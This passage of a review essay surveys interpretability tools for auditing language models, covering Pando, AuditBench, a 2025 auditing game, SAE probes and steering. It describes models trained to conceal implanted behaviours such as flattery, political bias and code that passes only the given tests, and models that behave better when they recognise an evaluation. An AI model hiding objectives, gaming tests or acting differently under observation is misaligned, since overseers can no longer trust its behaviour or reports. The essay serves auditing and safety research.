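| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with tree voting instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

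The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points on either side of each figure. All the methods used the same models and examples, so the differences between the methods are probably more certain than those intervals suggest.

Asking the model for its reason worked best when it had learned to explain itself faithfully, and was more harmful than helpful when it had learned to mislead. RelP's accuracy barely changed, because it does not depend on what the model writes. RelP was 2.4 points less accurate than the model's own reason in the faithful condition and 5.6 points more accurate in the misleading one. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model explains itself honestly has some reason to prefer RelP.

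RelP has a smaller advantage over tree voting, which uses no access to the model's internals. Tree voting generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten examples, and lets the rest vote on each new input. It beat GPT-5.1 on the same examples in every condition and came within 0.2 to 3.1 points of RelP. Tree voting assumes that the rule is a tree, which a real auditor would not know. But its success shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the examples, so part of RelP's benefit may have come from helping GPT-5.1 reason about them.

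RelP did better at identifying which fields mattered. In the models without explanation training, its rules had an F1 score of 78.4% on this measure, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone, 60.2% for circuit tracing and 68.0% for tree voting, which Zhong and colleagues scored slightly differently. An auditor may still learn that price matters without learning whether the cutoff is $30,000 or $40,000, and a tree that uses four fields has 15 such cutoffs. On four-field trees, every method in the table scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about 10 points in the models trained without explanations or with misleading ones.

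### Reading the input or reading the decision

Zhong and colleagues also investigated why some tools helped and others did not. In the car models, the average RelP score for brand was 10.2 if the model's rule used brand and 3.0 if it did not. For a comparable score from SAE features, they counted the features whose labels mentioned the field. The count for brand was 4.9 if the rule used it and 4.6 if it did not, and the count for condition was 123.2 if the rule used it and 110.2 if it did not. The SAE count depended much more on which field was being counted than on whether the rule used that field.

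To measure this pattern, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from which field it was, how much more came from the field's value (such as BMW or Toyota), and how much more from whether the rule used the field:

| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
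| SAE features, favouring distinctive ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens the model favours at that point. Like most SAE features, it mainly reflects what the text is about. A feature for BMWs is active whenever the car is a BMW, even if the model would give the same answer for a Toyota. Gradients measure how the answer changes with the input, which is closer to what the auditor needs.

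The scores from ranking SAE features by gradient reflected almost nothing, although the method might have been expected to combine the two strengths. The labels may partly explain this, because a feature that affects the decision is not counted here unless its label names the field. For one car, the top-ranked features in the first layer included one labelled "code structure and related programming concepts". The analysis covers only the five two-valued fields of the car models and leaves out circuit tracing, so it does not explain why the attribution graphs failed to help.

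### Would a different test favour circuits?

Pando suits input attribution unusually well because the text states every relevant fact and the rule depends on only a few of them. A model's tendency to flatter users or favour one country may not depend on any particular word, in which case a score for each word would be much less informative. Pando's models are also small, and each learned its rule through brief fine-tuning.

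Pando tests attribution graphs together with a particular way of using them, and the auditor, GPT-5.1, may have read them poorly. Researchers designed these graphs for people to inspect, group and test by intervention, but GPT-5.1 received a very long list of nodes and edges and could not run experiments. Automatic grouping like Birardi and Paulo's might have made the same graphs more useful.

Zhong and colleagues also used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, which were trained before this fine-tuning. If fine-tuning taught a model to use new directions, the dictionary may have no features for them. To check this, the researchers mixed one part general text with four parts training examples to try to keep the models closer to the original. SAE features still did about as well as the examples alone, at 82.5% against 83.0% with one kind of text and 80.1% against 78.4% with another. This check covered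 only car models with up to three fields and again left out circuit tracing. Mixing in general text also does not ensure that a new rule uses old features. Training new dictionaries on the fine-tuned models would be a more direct test.

Zhong and colleagues also asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to look for a better method. Over about 25 hours it tried 78 variants, including some with SAE features and attention weights. The best one combined RelP with the model's own reason and a procedure for checking candidate rules against the examples. It reached 82.7% on the car models, versus 80.7% for RelP alone. The agent found better ways to use the gradient information but no new source of information.

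### Hidden behaviours that nobody has described

Pando's auditor knows which decision to explain and which ten fields to consider. In many audits, the harder task is noticing that there is something to explain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests.

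The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stronger method, called KTO, that also penalised confessions. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model counted the audit as a success if any guess captured the behaviour. The agent repeated each audit 16 times.

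With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolded black-box tools, used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts, ran them all, and returned the results. One removed the chat format and let the audited model continue raw text, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the audited model write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the opening words of its reply (51.6%). Without the auxiliary model, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Much of the gain therefore came from trying many good prompts, which the agent rarely did by itself. In two-thirds of the audits where raw text completion was available, the agent never used it.

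The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These tools helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and by 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. The black-box tools also helped little with the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on these models.

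SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent with chat alone found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. With SAEs, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. Activation oracles led to success in 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools in 15.

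A tool could also find good evidence that the agent failed to use. On a model that cheated on programming problems, the SAEs identified features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might narrow the gap, which could change the ranking of tools.

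The comparison also gave the scaffolded tools an advantage in choosing prompts. The SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles used the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools could tailor prompts to a hint from the agent. A behaviour that appears only in a particular situation may not be detectable in activations from generic prompts. AuditBench did not include input attribution or circuit tracing, so it does not show how those methods would compare.

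Models fine-tuned for one behaviour may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged during ordinary training, because such fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in the activations. Raw text completion probably benefits even more from these artefacts of training. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, perhaps because the models reproduced parts of documents that described their own behaviour. No such documents would exist for an unwanted trait that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

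### The 2025 auditing game

Human teams carried out the best-known successful audit that used internal analysis. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective that involved exploiting flaws in its training rewards. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Feature analysis with SAEs was among the techniques that helped.

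The game shows that SAEs can contribute to a real investigation, but not how much they contributed. The teams used different techniques, and a few teams working on one model provide too little data to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users. People also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, which is one reason Sheshadri and colleagues used agents. They report that in another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, which is a reason not to rely on questioning alone.

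### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Auditors sometimes know exactly what they are looking for, such as users trying to get help with something harmful. They can then collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, which estimates

P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is a vector of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe of this kind is cheap, but w is a list of thousands of weights with no obvious meaning. A sparse probe uses a few SAE features in place of x, so a person can read which concepts it relies on.

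In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They expected a probe that used only a few features to ignore coincidental patterns in the training data, and so work better on new kinds of prompt. They trained the probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including some that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on other datasets and jailbreaks, and on harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a passage in capital letters.

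Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

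The SAEs did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket, and a probe could have used the formatting instead of the content. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the ordinary probes benefited too. They think they might have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

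In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same across a wider range of datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The simpler methods also did about as well at finding spurious patterns and poor-quality data. In their own account of the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

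SAEs have also done poorly at steering a model's output. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several steering methods and concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The benchmark includes prompting, which often works better than methods that alter activations. MIB similarly found that SAE features are no better than neurons at locating causal variables.

However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that SAE-based probes beat ordinary ones when little compute is available at the time of use. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that most comparisons may understate the practical value of SAEs because they use clean, well-labelled training data that resembles the test data. Goodfire develops SAEs, so it has a stake in the answer. The DeepMind test partly addresses this objection,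 because its test data differed from its training data.

These results do not make probes a substitute for circuits, because a probe can detect a property such as harmful intent without showing what the model does with that information. Training a probe also requires someone to have thought of the property and be able to label it. SAEs learn their features without labels, so the best remaining case for them is in exploration, where the auditor does not yet know what to look for.

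### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

After these results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They still consider SAEs useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but they suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

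This way of choosing research is now called pragmatic interpretability. Barez and colleagues credit Nanda and others with stating it in 2025. Pragmatic researchers pick a task that they can measure on today's models and that resembles a future safety problem, then use whatever method works, even one that doesn't involve the model's internals. The auditing game is such a task, because finding a planted objective resembles finding one that arose by accident.

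Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that tracing mechanisms is probably the wrong goal. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could do the same job. They also warn that simplified explanations leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

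The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of a whole model. But a circuit explains only one behaviour, and software can search an explanation too long for anyone to remember. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because researchers usually test a circuit by its average performance on similar prompts, which reveals little about unusual ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds directions for broad traits such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them. AuditBench included a tool of this kind, with mixed results. Steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to misbehaviour they had never been trained in. Another steering vector, derived from prompts that elicited confessions, was one of the two best white-box tools. Researchers evidently still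 need to check what a direction does, even when they work with broad traits instead of circuits.

According to Barez and colleagues, Gao (2025) takes the ambitious position that researchers should still aim for a complete account of how models compute. Tests can show that a model misbehaves, but a model that passes them may still misbehave in a situation that nobody tested. A complete account could in principle rule out such hidden failures. Gao proposes measuring progress with standards that current methods can partly meet, then making those standards stricter. Examples include whether a feature's label predicts its activity and whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient.

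No current method comes close to ruling out a hidden failure. Even in the best of the attribution graphs that Zhuo and colleagues measured, over a third of the influence on the output began at error nodes, and that share could include a mechanism nobody has found. The ambitious case therefore depends on future progress, and poor results on today's tasks are weaker evidence against it than against claims that SAEs are already useful. Those results still matter, because features that miss harmful intent when a simple probe can find it are a doubtful basis for a complete account.

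The two positions differ mainly on what to fund. A developer who must decide next month whether to release a model needs a method that works now, which favours the pragmatic approach. Someone who wants assurance that a much more capable model has no hidden objective may need evidence beyond what any probe or set of prompts can supply.

### Internal analysis before a release

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Most of those tests examine behaviour, so they are less reliable if the model can recognise a test. Anthropic used internal analysis to address this problem in its 2025 evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved differently when a prompt contained signs of an evaluation, so good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence about ordinary use.

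As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and tested the model again. The usual way to construct such a vector is to run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and average the difference in its activations:

v = average(activations on prompts that seem like tests − activations on similar ordinary prompts)

Subtracting a multiple of v while the model runs should then make it act less as if someone were testing it:

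x → x − αv

where α sets the strength. If the model misbehaves more after this change, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The researchers did not have to know which heads or features detect an evaluation, which is why Barez and colleagues present the case as pragmatic interpretability.

However, the steered model differs somewhat from the one people will use. Subtracting v may affect other things that the direction represents, such as caution, and may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, because if it also increases misbehaviour, the cause may only be damage to the model. Vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the prompts used to make them, so suppressing awareness of one kind of test may leave the model able to recognise others.

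OpenAI's monitorability tests of GPT-6 Astra relied instead on the model's actions and written reasoning. Astra writes down less of its reasoning, which makes internal analysis more attractive as a supplement. But a monitor that uses activations would need to be compared with one that uses only the model's text and actions, as with the tools in Pando and AuditBench.
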